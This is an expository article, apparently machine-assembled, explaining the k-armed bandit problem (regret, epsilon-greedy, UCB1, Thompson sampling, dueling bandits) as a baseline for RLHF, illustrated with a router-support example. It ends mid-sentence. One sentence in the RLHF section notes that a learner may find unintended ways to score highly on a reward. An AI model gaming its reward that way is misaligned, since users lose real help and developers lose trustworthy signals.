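# The k-armed bandit problem as the baseline for reinforcement learning from human feedback

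## The bandit problem and RLHF in outline

The k-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. On each turn, a learner picks one of k options and receives a random reward. Each option has a fixed average reward that the learner does not know, and the learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. Its aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. The learner is like a gambler at a machine with k arms, so researchers call the options arms. A website choosing which advertisement to show its next visitor faces roughly this problem, as does a doctor with several untested treatments and a queue of patients.

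The bandit problem is the simplest case of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning concerned with learning behavior from rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives its reward from people's judgments instead of using one written in advance. People compare a system's outputs, usually two at a time, and indicate which they prefer, and the training procedure turns those preferences into a reward. Developers use RLHF mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models first learn to continue text and then need further training to answer people helpfully. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) credit RLHF with a central role in the development of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

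A language model that answers a prompt also picks one option out of many without knowing for certain which is best. This makes the bandit problem, which is simpler and well understood, a useful baseline for seeing what RLHF adds.

### Arms, rewards and regret

The problem has K arms (the literature writes both K and k) and lasts T rounds. Arm $i$ has a fixed probability distribution of rewards with mean $\mu_i$. In each round $t$ the learner chooses an arm $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, drawn independently at random from that arm's distribution. The learner never finds out what rewards the other arms would have given in that round. It knows K and possibly T, but none of the distributions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call this the stochastic bandit problem. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*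 (2026) uses the same set-up for a film library, where the arms are the films and T is the length of a user's visit to the site.

The assumption that the distributions stay fixed matters. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also analyze a rigged casino, where the owner sets every payoff as he pleases and may watch how the gambler plays. In that setting, the gambler has to randomize his choices to have any hope of doing well.

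The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward a learner loses by not choosing the best arm every time. Write $\mu^*$ for the largest of the K means. Then

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

The difference $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ is the gap of arm $i$. If the learner has chosen arm $i$ a total of $N_i$ times by the end, the same sum regroups as

$$R_T = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i N_i ,$$

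so the order of the choices drops out. All that counts is how often the learner chose each inferior arm, and how inferior that arm was.

The running example is a support system with three possible answers, A, B and C, to one prompt, a question about a router that keeps losing its connection. Each time the system shows an answer, the user marks it 1 if it helped and 0 if it did not. The true mean rewards are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, so the gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The system has no access to these numbers. If it shows each answer 100 times, its regret is 100 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.4 = 50. The expected number of helpful marks is 160, compared with 210 if it showed A all 300 times.

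Had the system shown B all 300 times, its regret would have been only 30, but that regret would keep growing by 0.1 a round for as long as it showed B. A system with a regret of 50 from its trials can switch to A and add no more, if its averages rank the answers correctly, which happens roughly nine times in ten with 100 trials of each. After round 500, its total regret is lower. Exploration is choosing an arm to learn about it, and exploitation is choosing the arm that looks best now. The two conflict because rewards are noisy. After a single trial of each answer, there is a 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% chance that A has failed and B has succeeded, and a system that relied on those results would settle on the wrong answer. The number of trials needed depends on the gaps between the arms' average rewards, which the learner does not know.

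A learner cannot compute its own regret because it does not know the arms' true means. Regret is used by whoever analyzes the method and knows, or assumes, those means. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this quantity pseudo-regret and distinguish it from a stricter version, which compares the learner's actual total reward with that of whichever arm happened to give the most in that particular run. Pseudo-regret measures only the effect of the learner's choices, while the stricter version also includes the effect of luck, which alone generally contributes an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$.

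The bandit problem was studied before it had that name. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, worked out how to judge from two small samples which of two success rates is probably higher, so that early results under different treatments could help plan further research. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace the interest in bandit problems to this medical question. The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the general formulation. Statisticians had mostly fixed the size and make-up of a sample before the experiment began, but Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, asked what they could gain by letting each observation determine where to take the next. His example was a choice between two coins of unknown bias, with one dollar paid for every head. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, a memoir of his work, identify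 this as the k-armed bandit problem with k = 2.

Robbins measured a rule by its average loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs", which is regret divided by the number of rounds. Picking a coin at random and sticking to it has an expected loss of up to 50 cents a toss. Keeping the coin after heads and switching after tails limits the long-run loss to about 17 cents a toss. Robbins proved that the long-run loss falls to zero under a rule that returns to each coin on a sparse fixed schedule and otherwise tosses the one with the better average. He also stressed that his problem has no terminal decision about which coin is better, and that only the results of the tosses count.

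### Contexts and changing states

In reinforcement learning terms, the problem so far has a single state. The learner is always in the same situation, and nothing it does in one round changes the rewards the arms will give in the next.

A contextual bandit relaxes the first of these conditions. Before each choice, the learner sees a context, which is information that the mean rewards may depend on. Suppose that half of the people with router trouble are beginners and half are network engineers. Answer A averages 0.9 with beginners and 0.5 with engineers, B averages 0.4 and 0.8, and C averages 0.3 with both. The overall means are still 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, so a learner that cannot tell the users apart does best by showing A to everyone. One that can tell them apart can average 0.85 by showing A to beginners and B to engineers. It has to learn a policy instead of a single best arm. A policy is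 a rule that gives, for each context, the arm to choose or, more usually, the probability of choosing each arm. The learner could run a separate bandit for each of the two kinds of user, but this would not work when the contexts are prompts, because few prompts recur word for word and whatever it learns from one has to carry over to others.

Even in a contextual bandit, a choice affects only the reward of its own round, but in a Markov decision process it also affects later states. The learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Its goal is to maximize the total reward, in which a reward $h$ steps ahead is usually multiplied by $\gamma^h$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose B now ends by asking which router the user has, so that the best second reply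 averages 0.9, whereas users who have seen A come back with a vague complaint to which the best reply averages 0.5. Over two steps, A is worth $0.7 + 0.5\gamma$ and B is worth $0.6 + 0.9\gamma$, so B is the better first answer for any discount factor above 0.25, although A has the higher immediate reward.

The main difficulty a bandit learner avoids is working out which of several earlier choices led to a reward, since each reward follows from one choice. In *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) say that bandit algorithms are simpler and need less computation because they rely on immediate feedback, and that this has made them popular in advertising and recommendation.

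### RLHF in three steps

All of this assumes that a reward arrives after each choice. For the router question that is at least plausible, since users can report whether an answer helped. For a request to explain a poem or break bad news tactfully, it is hard to say what a program should measure. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a reward that looks sensible can go wrong, because the learner may find unintended ways to score highly. RLHF takes the goal from people's judgments instead.

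Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 to learn from preferences between behaviors instead of numerical rewards. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues applied it to Atari games and simulated robots, with people comparing short stretches of behavior. The name RLHF came later and now also covers other kinds of feedback, such as scores, corrections and written comments, though comparisons are still the standard case.

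For language models, the procedure normally starts from a model that developers have already trained to imitate good human-written answers. Three steps follow.

1. **Collect comparisons.** The developers take a prompt, obtain two or more responses to it, and ask a person which is better.
2. **Fit a reward model.** They train a second model to give any prompt and response a numerical score, in such a way that the responses people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
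3. **Train the policy.** They adjust the language model, which is the policy here, so that it becomes more likely to produce responses with high scores. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from the model they started with, the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the first step with an entry from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on the answers of various language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Nobody can tell from the preference alone whether the correct name or the cautious advice decided it, and the reward model is trained on many thousands of such choices.

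The second step makes the procedure practical, because people can compare only so many responses, while the third step needs a score for every response the policy tries, including those no person has read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, therefore treats RLHF as a system of three parts and not simply as reinforcement learning applied to language models. The steps can also be repeated. In the general scheme of Kaufmann and colleagues, people judge outputs of the newly trained policy, the reward model learns from the new judgments, and policy training resumes.

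Robbins's problem has no terminal decision, since every toss counts toward the total. RLHF does have one when developers pay people to compare responses. A poor response then does little harm beyond wasting the reader's time, and the developers care about the model they have at the end. Regret summed over the rounds of data collection is not obviously the right way to measure the quality of that final decision.

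### A textbook contrast

*Reinforcement learning with human feedback*, an appendix to Manning's textbook *LLMs in Production*, briefly compares the bandit problem with RLHF. According to the appendix, traditional reinforcement learning "typically involves solving the k-armed bandit problem", in which an algorithm explores k options to find the one with the highest reward. In RLHF, people rank the options instead, and their rankings are used to fine-tune the model.

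This is sound as a first orientation. The bandit problem is the simplest case of learning from rewards, and RLHF is named for a change in where the feedback comes from. However, two points need correcting.

The first concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, most of which is not about bandits. A program that learns chess or a robot that learns to walk has to deal with states that change in response to what it does, and Kaufmann and colleagues follow the standard practice of defining the whole subject in terms of Markov decision processes. Oddly enough, the bandit label suits RLHF for language models rather better. Many of its methods, Liu and colleagues observe, treat prompts as independent of one another and each complete response as a single action, which is a contextual bandit. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) adopts the same form, with preferences between pairs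 of responses in place of direct rewards. Whether states change and where the feedback comes from are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Each choice affects only its own round | Choices change later states |
|---|---|---|
| **Numerical rewards** | k-armed and contextual bandits | Markov decision processes, as in games and robotics |
| **People's comparisons** | RLHF for single responses to a prompt | RLHF for Atari games and simulated robots |

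Bandit theory also has a version for comparisons, the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two arms and sees only which one won.

The second correction is that people's rankings determine the reward model's scores rather than directly picking the language model's answers. In the standard three-step procedure, the second step produces a reward model whose scores estimate what people want. Training then maximizes those scores much as any other reinforcement learning method maximizes its reward. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

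Suppose that the comparisons of the three router answers were few or careless, and that the reward model gives B a score of 0.75 and A only 0.65. A bandit learner with the same mistaken estimates would show B and collect marks from users, and B's average would fall toward 0.6. The language model in training gets no such correction. The reward model returns 0.75 every time the language model produces B, so more training only makes B more likely, and users keep losing 0.1 per answer until someone collects new comparisons.

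## Choosing among options when each choice returns a reward

In the running example, answer A helps 70% of the users who see it, B helps 60% and C helps 30%. The support system can learn only how many users have seen each answer and how many of them it helped. Bandit methods differ in how they use these counts to choose the next answer to show.

### Estimating an arm's mean

The natural estimate of an arm's mean reward is the average of the rewards it has given so far. The learner does not have to store those rewards. If $\hat\mu$ is the average before the arm's $n$-th trial and $r$ is the new reward, then

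$$\hat\mu_{\text{new}} = \hat\mu + \frac{1}{n}\left(r - \hat\mu\right).$$

Suppose A has helped 14 of its first 20 users, so its average is 0.70. If the next user marks it 0, the average falls by 1/21 of 0.70, to 0.667. Each new reward has less weight in the update than the one before, and the average approaches the true mean as long as the learner keeps choosing the arm.

The average for A settles slowly. After 20 trials its standard deviation is about 0.10, as large as the gap between A and B, and after 100 trials it is still about 0.05. Halving the error takes four times as many trials, which is the main reason small gaps are hard to detect.

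### Why the highest average is not enough

The obvious rule, called greedy choice, is to try each answer once and then always show the one with the highest average reward. Suppose A fails with its first user and B succeeds. B will fail with many later users, but its average stays above 0 because it includes that first success. A's average stays at 0 because the system never shows A again. If A and B both fail and C succeeds, the system shows C for the rest of the run.

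The first of these accidents has a probability of 18%, as before, and reduces the expected reward by at least 0.1 a round. The second has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 3.6% and reduces it by 0.4 a round. Together they add at least 0.032 a round to the expected regret, or 32 over 1,000 rounds and more than 3,200 over 100,000. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds is called linear regret. A method with linear regret keeps making mistakes at the same rate however long it runs.

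*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which greedy choice has a one in four chance of getting stuck on the worse arm. It attributes the failure to partial feedback rather than to the data arriving one at a time. If every user rated all three answers, A's average would keep getting more accurate whether or not the system had chosen A, and low early ratings would soon have little effect on it.

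More trials at the start make the accident rarer but don't rule it out. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that greedy choice can still have linear regret after any fixed number of initial trials per arm. With five trials of each router answer, A has about a 1 in 400 chance of failing all five times, and less extreme bad luck can also cause the accident.

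The problem with greedy choice is easy to miss in testing because most runs look fine. In an example from *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), greedy choice has no regret after the first trials in 81% of runs and never finds the best arm in at least 1%, so a developer who tried it ten times would probably see nothing wrong.

Greedy choice does better when there are many arms. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) reports simulations with mean rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and proves that in such a many-armed setting the regret of greedy choice grows more slowly than T, though not as slowly as possible. If hundreds of arms are nearly as good as the best one, a learner can drop several of them after unlucky rewards and still end up with a good arm. The paper calls this free exploration and recommends greedy methods for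 practical problems with many arms. A learner with only three arms lacks these alternatives. A penalty for straying from a reference policy, as in RLHF, also affects how greedy choice performs, since it keeps the learner from dropping any arm that the reference policy might choose.

### Exploring at random

Epsilon-greedy is the smallest repair to the greedy rule. The developer picks a small probability ε, and in each round the learner does the following:

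1. With probability 1 − ε, choose the arm with the highest average.
2. Otherwise, choose one of the K arms at random, with equal chances.
3. Observe the reward and update that arm's average.

With ε = 0.1 and three answers, each answer is chosen in at least one round in 30 on average, so A's average eventually recovers from a bad start. The method needs no assumption about how the rewards vary, takes a few lines of code, and carries over easily to problems with contexts or changing states.

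The weakness of ε-greedy is that it never stops choosing at random. A system that chose at random in all 1,000 rounds would lose (0 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3 a round, or about 167 in total. With ε = 0.1, the system loses a tenth of that, about 17, in its random rounds, and it loses more in the other rounds whenever B or C happens to have the highest observed average. Over 100,000 rounds, the random choices lose about 1,667, mostly from trying C long after its average is known to be low. The regret therefore also grows linearly, but with a smaller slope.

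Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, let ε shrink over time. In round $t$ they set it to

$$\varepsilon_t = \min\left\{1, \frac{cK}{d^2 t}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $d$ is a positive number no larger than the smallest gap. They proved that for a large enough $c$, such as any value above 5, the chance of choosing an inferior arm falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$. The total regret then grows only with the logarithm of T.

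However, the developer has to know something about the gaps to set $d$, and the proven values are conservative. With $d$ = 0.1 and $c$ = 5 in the router example, ε stays at 1 until round 1,500, so in a run of 1,000 rounds the system would always choose at random and lose the full 167.

### Exploring first and then committing

Explore-then-commit does all its exploring at the beginning. The developer picks a number $m$. The learner chooses each arm $m$ times, then uses the arm with the highest average reward for all the remaining rounds.

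With $m$ = 100, the 300-round trial period produces a regret of 50. The system then has roughly a 7% chance of committing to B because B has the higher average, and a negligible chance of committing to C. Committing to B adds 70 to the regret over the other 700 rounds, so this possibility raises the expected regret by about 5, to about 55.

That is a third of the regret from random choice, but it is not the best value of $m$. For 1,000 rounds, about 30 trials of each answer would be best. The risk of committing to B rises to about 21%, but the trial period adds only 15 to the regret, and the total expected regret falls to about 34. For 100,000 rounds, 30 trials of each answer would give an expected regret above 2,000, whereas about 300 would reduce it to roughly 200.

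For rewards between 0 and 1, a general bound shows the same two costs:

$$R_T \le m\sum_i \Delta_i + (T - mK)\sum_i \Delta_i\, e^{-m\Delta_i^2}.$$

The first sum is the regret from the trials, and it grows with $m$. The second is the regret from committing to a wrong arm, and it shrinks as $m$ grows. The value of $m$ that balances them depends on $T$, which the developer may know, and on the gaps, which the developer runs the trials to estimate. A developer who sets $m$ from $T$ alone can guarantee regret of order $T^{2/3}$, which grows more slowly than linear regret but much faster than logarithmic regret.

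One way around this is for the learner to alternate between the arms and drop one as soon as its average falls behind by more than chance would explain. It would drop C early but take much longer to decide between A and B.

Explore-then-commit has practical advantages that regret does not measure. Its trial period is an ordinary experiment, so people can inspect the results before using them to choose an option, and it still works when rewards arrive late. Explore-then-commit is also the closest of these methods to the usual order of work in RLHF, where developers collect judgments first and optimize afterwards.

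### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Neither method uses the averages and the counts together. Epsilon-greedy picks its random arm without regard to how promising or how uncertain that arm is, and explore-then-commit ignores everything it could learn after the trial period. Upper confidence bound methods, or UCB methods, give each arm a score that is high if the arm has done well or if the learner has seldom tried it. Auer and colleagues simplified an earlier method of this kind and named the result UCB1. It works as follows:

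1. Choose every arm once.
2. After $t$ rounds, compute for each arm $i$ the index

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

   where $\hat\mu_i$ is its average so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has chosen it.

3. Choose the arm with the highest index, observe the reward, and return to step 2.

Suppose the system has shown A 20 times, B 8 times and C 5 times, with averages of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. Then $t$ = 33, and the indices are

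- for A, 0.70 + 0.59 = 1.29;
- for B, 0.50 + 0.93 = 1.43;
- for C, 0.40 + 1.18 = 1.58.

The system shows C, which has the lowest average. If C fails, its index drops to about 1.42 and B's rises slightly to 1.44, so the system shows B next. If C helps, its index stays at about 1.58 and the system shows it again. Each time the learner chooses an arm, that arm's bonus shrinks and the others' bonuses grow slowly, so no arm is permanently ruled out.

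The square root comes from a standard inequality about averages of bounded random variables. For a given number of trials, the probability that an arm's index lies below its true mean is at most $t^{-4}$, which is less than one in a million after 33 rounds. The index is therefore an optimistic but defensible guess at the mean. When the learner chooses the arm with the highest index, either the arm is as good as hoped or the learner gets the evidence it needs to lower its estimate. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this optimism in the face of uncertainty, a principle behind many other bandit methods.

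The regret bound follows from counting how often an inferior arm can win. Once arm $i$ has had $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ trials, its bonus is at most half its gap. From then on it can have the highest index only if its own average is too high by more than the bonus, or the best arm's average is too low by more than the bonus, and both are rare. The expected number of trials of arm $i$ is therefore at most $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ plus a small constant. Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives

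$$R_T \le 8\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i .$$

Auer and colleagues proved this for every T and for any rewards between 0 and 1. The main argument for UCB1 is that the developer does not have to know the gaps or the length of the run.

The guarantee is of little use for short runs. In the router example, it limits the loss over 1,000 rounds to about 693, but a system that showed C every time would lose only 400. The guarantee starts to be useful over 100,000 rounds, where it limits the loss to about 1,153, compared with about 16,667 for random choice.

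In practice, UCB1's bonus is larger than necessary. Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-tuned, which reduces the bonus using an estimate of how much each arm's rewards vary. In the situation above, its indices would be about 0.91 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.82 for C, so the system would show A. UCB1-tuned did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

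### Choosing by a random draw from the evidence

Thompson sampling comes from the 1933 paper in which Thompson compared two success rates. For rewards of 0 and 1, the learner treats each arm's unknown mean as a random quantity that could at first lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule turns this into a beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$, a curve that peaks at the observed success rate and narrows as the trials add up. In each round the learner takes these steps:

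1. For each arm, draw one value at random from its current distribution.
2. Choose the arm with the highest value.
3. Observe the reward and add 1 to that arm's successes or failures.

With the same counts as before, A has 14 successes and 6 failures, B has 4 and 4, and C has 2 and 3. A's draw is the highest about 76% of the time, and B and C share the remaining 24%, with B ahead of C. Thompson sampling thus shows each answer as often as that answer is likely to be the best, given the evidence and the starting assumption. With these counts, UCB1 would always show C, and epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would show A 93% of the time and divide the rest equally between B and C.

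Thompson did not analyze the method's regret, and for a long time nobody had a good analysis. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that Agrawal and Goyal proved the first logarithmic regret bound in 2012, and that later work improved it to essentially the level known for UCB methods. They attribute the recent interest in the method to its flexibility. For example, a developer who already knows that most answers of a certain type help about half of users can start from a distribution centered on one half. If that distribution is narrow and centered far from the true value, the learner needs more trials to correct it.

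### How low regret can go

UCB1 and Thompson sampling both have regret that grows with the logarithm of T. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that no method worth using can have regret that grows more slowly. For rewards of 0 and 1, the result in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R_T}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,(\ln p - \ln q) + (1-p)\,\bigl(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\bigr),$$

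where $R_T$ is the expected regret. The quantity kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly trials of an arm with mean $p$ rule out the possibility that its mean is $q$.

The bound applies only to methods that do reasonably well whichever arm is best. More precisely, in every such problem the expected number of trials of each inferior arm must grow more slowly than any positive power of T. A system that always shows A has no regret in the router example, where A is the best arm, but it would have linear regret if another arm were best. *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* uses a similar case to explain why the theorem must exclude such rules.

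The proof uses a second world in which B's mean is slightly above 0.7, so that B is the best answer and a good method must show it nearly all the time. If the method stops showing B after $n$ trials of it in the real world, the same results would occur in the second world with roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(0.6,\,0.7)}$ times the probability. Stopping there would lose an amount of reward proportional to T. To keep this risk acceptable, the factor has to be about $1/T$, so $n$ must be about $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(0.6, 0.7)$.

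For B the divergence is 0.0226, so the method must show it about $44\ln T$ times in the long run. C is much easier to rule out and needs only about $3\ln T$ trials. B adds $4.4\ln T$ to the regret and C adds $1.2\ln T$, so B, the second-best answer, accounts for nearly four fifths of the unavoidable loss. Every tenfold increase in the length of the run adds about 13 to the total regret. UCB1's guarantee has the same form with a much larger constant, $100\ln T$ in this example. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, a later method, KL-UCB, which builds its index from the divergence, can come as close as desired to the Lai–Robbins constant for 0/1 rewards.

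The effect of the gaps is easier to see in a simplified version. *bandit theory part i* (2016), a set of lecture notes, shows that the bound is close to

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln T}{2\Delta_i},$$

apart from a factor that depends on the variance of the rewards. Telling two arms apart takes a number of trials proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, and each trial of the worse arm costs $\Delta$. If the gap halves, the learner needs four times as many trials at half the price, so the total cost doubles.

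The expected loss cannot keep growing as the gap shrinks to zero, because choosing an arm with gap $\Delta$ in every round loses only $\Delta T$. The loss is therefore largest at moderate gaps. If a learner spreads $T$ rounds over $K$ arms, each arm gets about $T/K$ trials, and its average reward has an error of order $\sqrt{K/T}$. The learner can detect a larger gap from the averages, and a smaller gap causes little loss. A gap of about this size can go undetected for the whole run, causing a loss of about $T\sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}$.

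For every method, there is some bandit problem with $K$ arms and $T$ rounds on which its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$. With three arms and 1,000 rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 55, and in the hardest problems the best arm's mean reward exceeds the others' by around 0.05. Ordinary UCB methods come within a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of this rate, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a modified version that achieves it up to a constant. This rate is consistent with the logarithmic one, because the logarithm describes regret on a fixed problem as the run gets longer, while the square root describes regret on the worst problem for a run of a given length.

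### The ten-armed testbed

Regret bounds leave out constants that matter in practice, so researchers also compare methods by simulation. The best-known test is Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's ten-armed testbed, a set of 2,000 bandit problems with ten arms each. Each arm's mean reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reward is that mean plus normal noise, also with variance 1. Each method runs on every problem for 1,000 rounds, and the results are averages over the 2,000 problems.

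Sutton and Barto first compared greedy choice with epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. Greedy choice improved slightly faster at the beginning and then leveled off at a reward of about 1 a round, while the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first results from the best arm were poor, and it never tried that arm again.

With ε = 0.1 the learner usually found the best arm sooner, but it could never choose that arm more than 91% of the time, because it picked a different arm at random in nine of every hundred rounds. With ε = 0.01 it improved more slowly but would eventually have done better, so the better setting depends on the length of the run.

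A UCB method spent the first ten rounds trying each arm once, and after that it did better than epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. Sutton and Barto then varied the settings of several methods and compared their average reward over the first 1,000 rounds. They also tested greedy choice with unrealistically high starting estimates, which make the learner try every arm before it settles, and the gradient bandit algorithm, which adjusts choice probabilities directly. Each method did best at intermediate settings, and UCB did best overall.

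This ranking applies to one family of problems. Exploration would have mattered more if the rewards had been noisier. Without noise, one trial of each arm would have been enough to identify the best one, and greedy choice might have come first.

Auer and colleagues tested other problems, with rewards of 0 and 1, either two or ten arms, and runs of 100,000 rounds. A well-tuned epsilon-greedy method with shrinking ε was almost always the best. It did worse on two of the ten-armed problems because it spread its exploration evenly over many inferior arms. But they had set $d$ to the true smallest gap and searched for a good value of $c$ on each problem, which a developer facing unknown arms cannot do. With poorly chosen values, the method's performance dropped quickly. UCB1-tuned usually came close to it without that search, which seems the more useful result for an unfamiliar problem.

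### Finding the best arm

All these methods count every reward. Sometimes only the final choice matters, as when a company tests three answers on paid volunteers and then publishes one. This problem is called best-arm identification, and regret is the wrong measure for it. In one version, the learner must find the best arm with a given confidence, say 95%, in as few trials as possible. In the other, it has a fixed number of trials and must minimize the chance of a wrong choice.

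The following table compares three ways of dividing 300 trials among the router answers.

| Trials of A, B and C | Regret during the trials | Chance that B's average beats A's |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 50 | about 7% |
| 140, 140, 20 | 22 | about 4% |
| 240, 50, 10 | 9 | about 9% |

The last division resembles what a learner with low regret would do, since it mostly shows A. It gives up the least reward but is the least reliable way to identify the best arm, because 50 trials of B leave B's average uncertain. The middle division is the most reliable, because 20 trials are enough to reject C and the rest go to A and B, which are harder to tell apart. A learner trying to identify the best arm should keep showing B even when it looks slightly worse than A.

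The difference grows with the length of the run. If the learner divides its trials sensibly, the chance of a wrong final choice falls exponentially with the number of trials, T. A method with logarithmic regret tries B only about a constant times $\ln T$ times, so its chance of a wrong final choice falls only as a power of T.

A company might also care about how bad a wrong choice would be. Simple regret measures this as the gap of the arm that the learner finally recommends. Recommending B loses an average of 0.1 in reward per future user and recommending C loses 0.4, but both mistakes count equally toward the probability of error.

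### How failure appears

In a simulation, the regret curve shows when a method is failing. Auer and colleagues found that regret grew linearly when they set a method's exploration too low, and logarithmically but with a large constant when they set it too high. Developers of a live system can't draw this curve and have to rely on the counts and averages alone.

Early lock-in is hard to detect in a live system because the system shows one answer nearly all the time and earns a steady average reward, just as it would if it had found the best answer. The warning sign is another answer whose low average comes from very few trials, none of them recent. Developers can also start several copies on different users. If the copies settle on different answers, either some have locked in on the wrong one or the answers are nearly equal. A sound method reduces the risk of lock-in but does not remove it.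 Even UCB methods occasionally have runs with regret proportional to T, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the probability of such a run falls only as a power of T.

Endless exploration is easier to detect. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, C gets about one round in 30, whether after 100 rounds or 100,000. Under UCB1, its share should keep falling. Early rounds are not enough to tell the two methods apart, because UCB1 also chooses weak arms often at first.

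Drift violates the assumption that means stay fixed. Suppose the system has shown A 900 times with an average of 0.70, and then a firmware update lowers A's true mean to 0.4. B, with a mean of 0.6, is now the best answer. A greedy system with an accurate estimate of B would need about 450 more trials of A before A's average fell below 0.6, and would accumulate about 90 in regret. The average adjusts slowly because it still includes the 900 trials that made it reliable before the update.

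The usual remedy is to replace $1/n$ in the update formula with a constant step size $\alpha$. A reward from $j$ trials ago then has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^j$, so older rewards count for less. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, A's estimate would fall below 0.6 after about 40 trials. The drawback is that the estimate keeps fluctuating by about 0.03 even if nothing changes.

A faster update helps only with arms that the learner still chooses. If the firmware update had instead raised C's mean to 0.9, a system that had committed to A would never detect the change. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε would, because it never stops trying C. Its random choices reduce total reward by 1,667 over 100,000 rounds when the means are fixed, but they protect the learner from missing a better arm when the means change.

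Some methods do not assume that the means are fixed. Exp3, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyze, chooses arms at random with probabilities that depend on their estimated past losses. Its expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ for any sequence of rewards fixed in advance. However, this regret is measured against the best single arm over the whole run. After a large change, the best plan may be to use A before the update and C after it, so a learner can meet the Exp3 guarantee and still be slow to switch.

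## Choosing among options when the feedback is a comparison

UCB1, Thompson sampling and the other bandit methods need a numerical reward after each choice. Suppose instead that the support system shows each user two answers to the router question, A and B, and the user says only which one is better. The system has no score to average. The comparison shows that the user preferred A to B this time, but not whether either answer fixed the router.

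*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) turned choosing among options by comparison into a bandit problem. Its main example was a search engine choosing among K ways of ranking its results. A whole ranking is hard to score reliably from a user's clicks, but if the engine mixes the results of two rankings into one list, the clicks show which of the two the user prefers.

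### Duels and the preference matrix

In each round of the dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two arms, possibly the same arm twice, and sees which one wins. Arm $i$ beats arm $j$ with a fixed probability $p_{ij}$, and each duel is independent of the others. These probabilities form the preference matrix, in which $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$ and $p_{ii} = 1/2$. Suppose the three router answers have the following matrix, where each entry is the probability that the row's answer beats the column's answer.

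| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **C** | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The gap between arms $i$ and $j$ is now the probability that $i$ beats $j$ minus one half, $\Delta_{ij} = p_{ij} - 1/2$. A has a gap of 0.10 over B and 0.25 over C.

The rates at which the answers help users (0.7, 0.6 and 0.3) do not determine this matrix, because two answers may both fix the router while most users prefer the shorter one. The matrix also has more unknown numbers than a list of means. With 100 arms there are 4,950 pairs, and a method that had to learn about all of them would be very slow.

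### Regret when the learner never sees the reward

Yue and colleagues measured regret against the best arm, written here as $*$. If the learner picks arms $a_t$ and $b_t$ in round $t$, its strong and weak regret are

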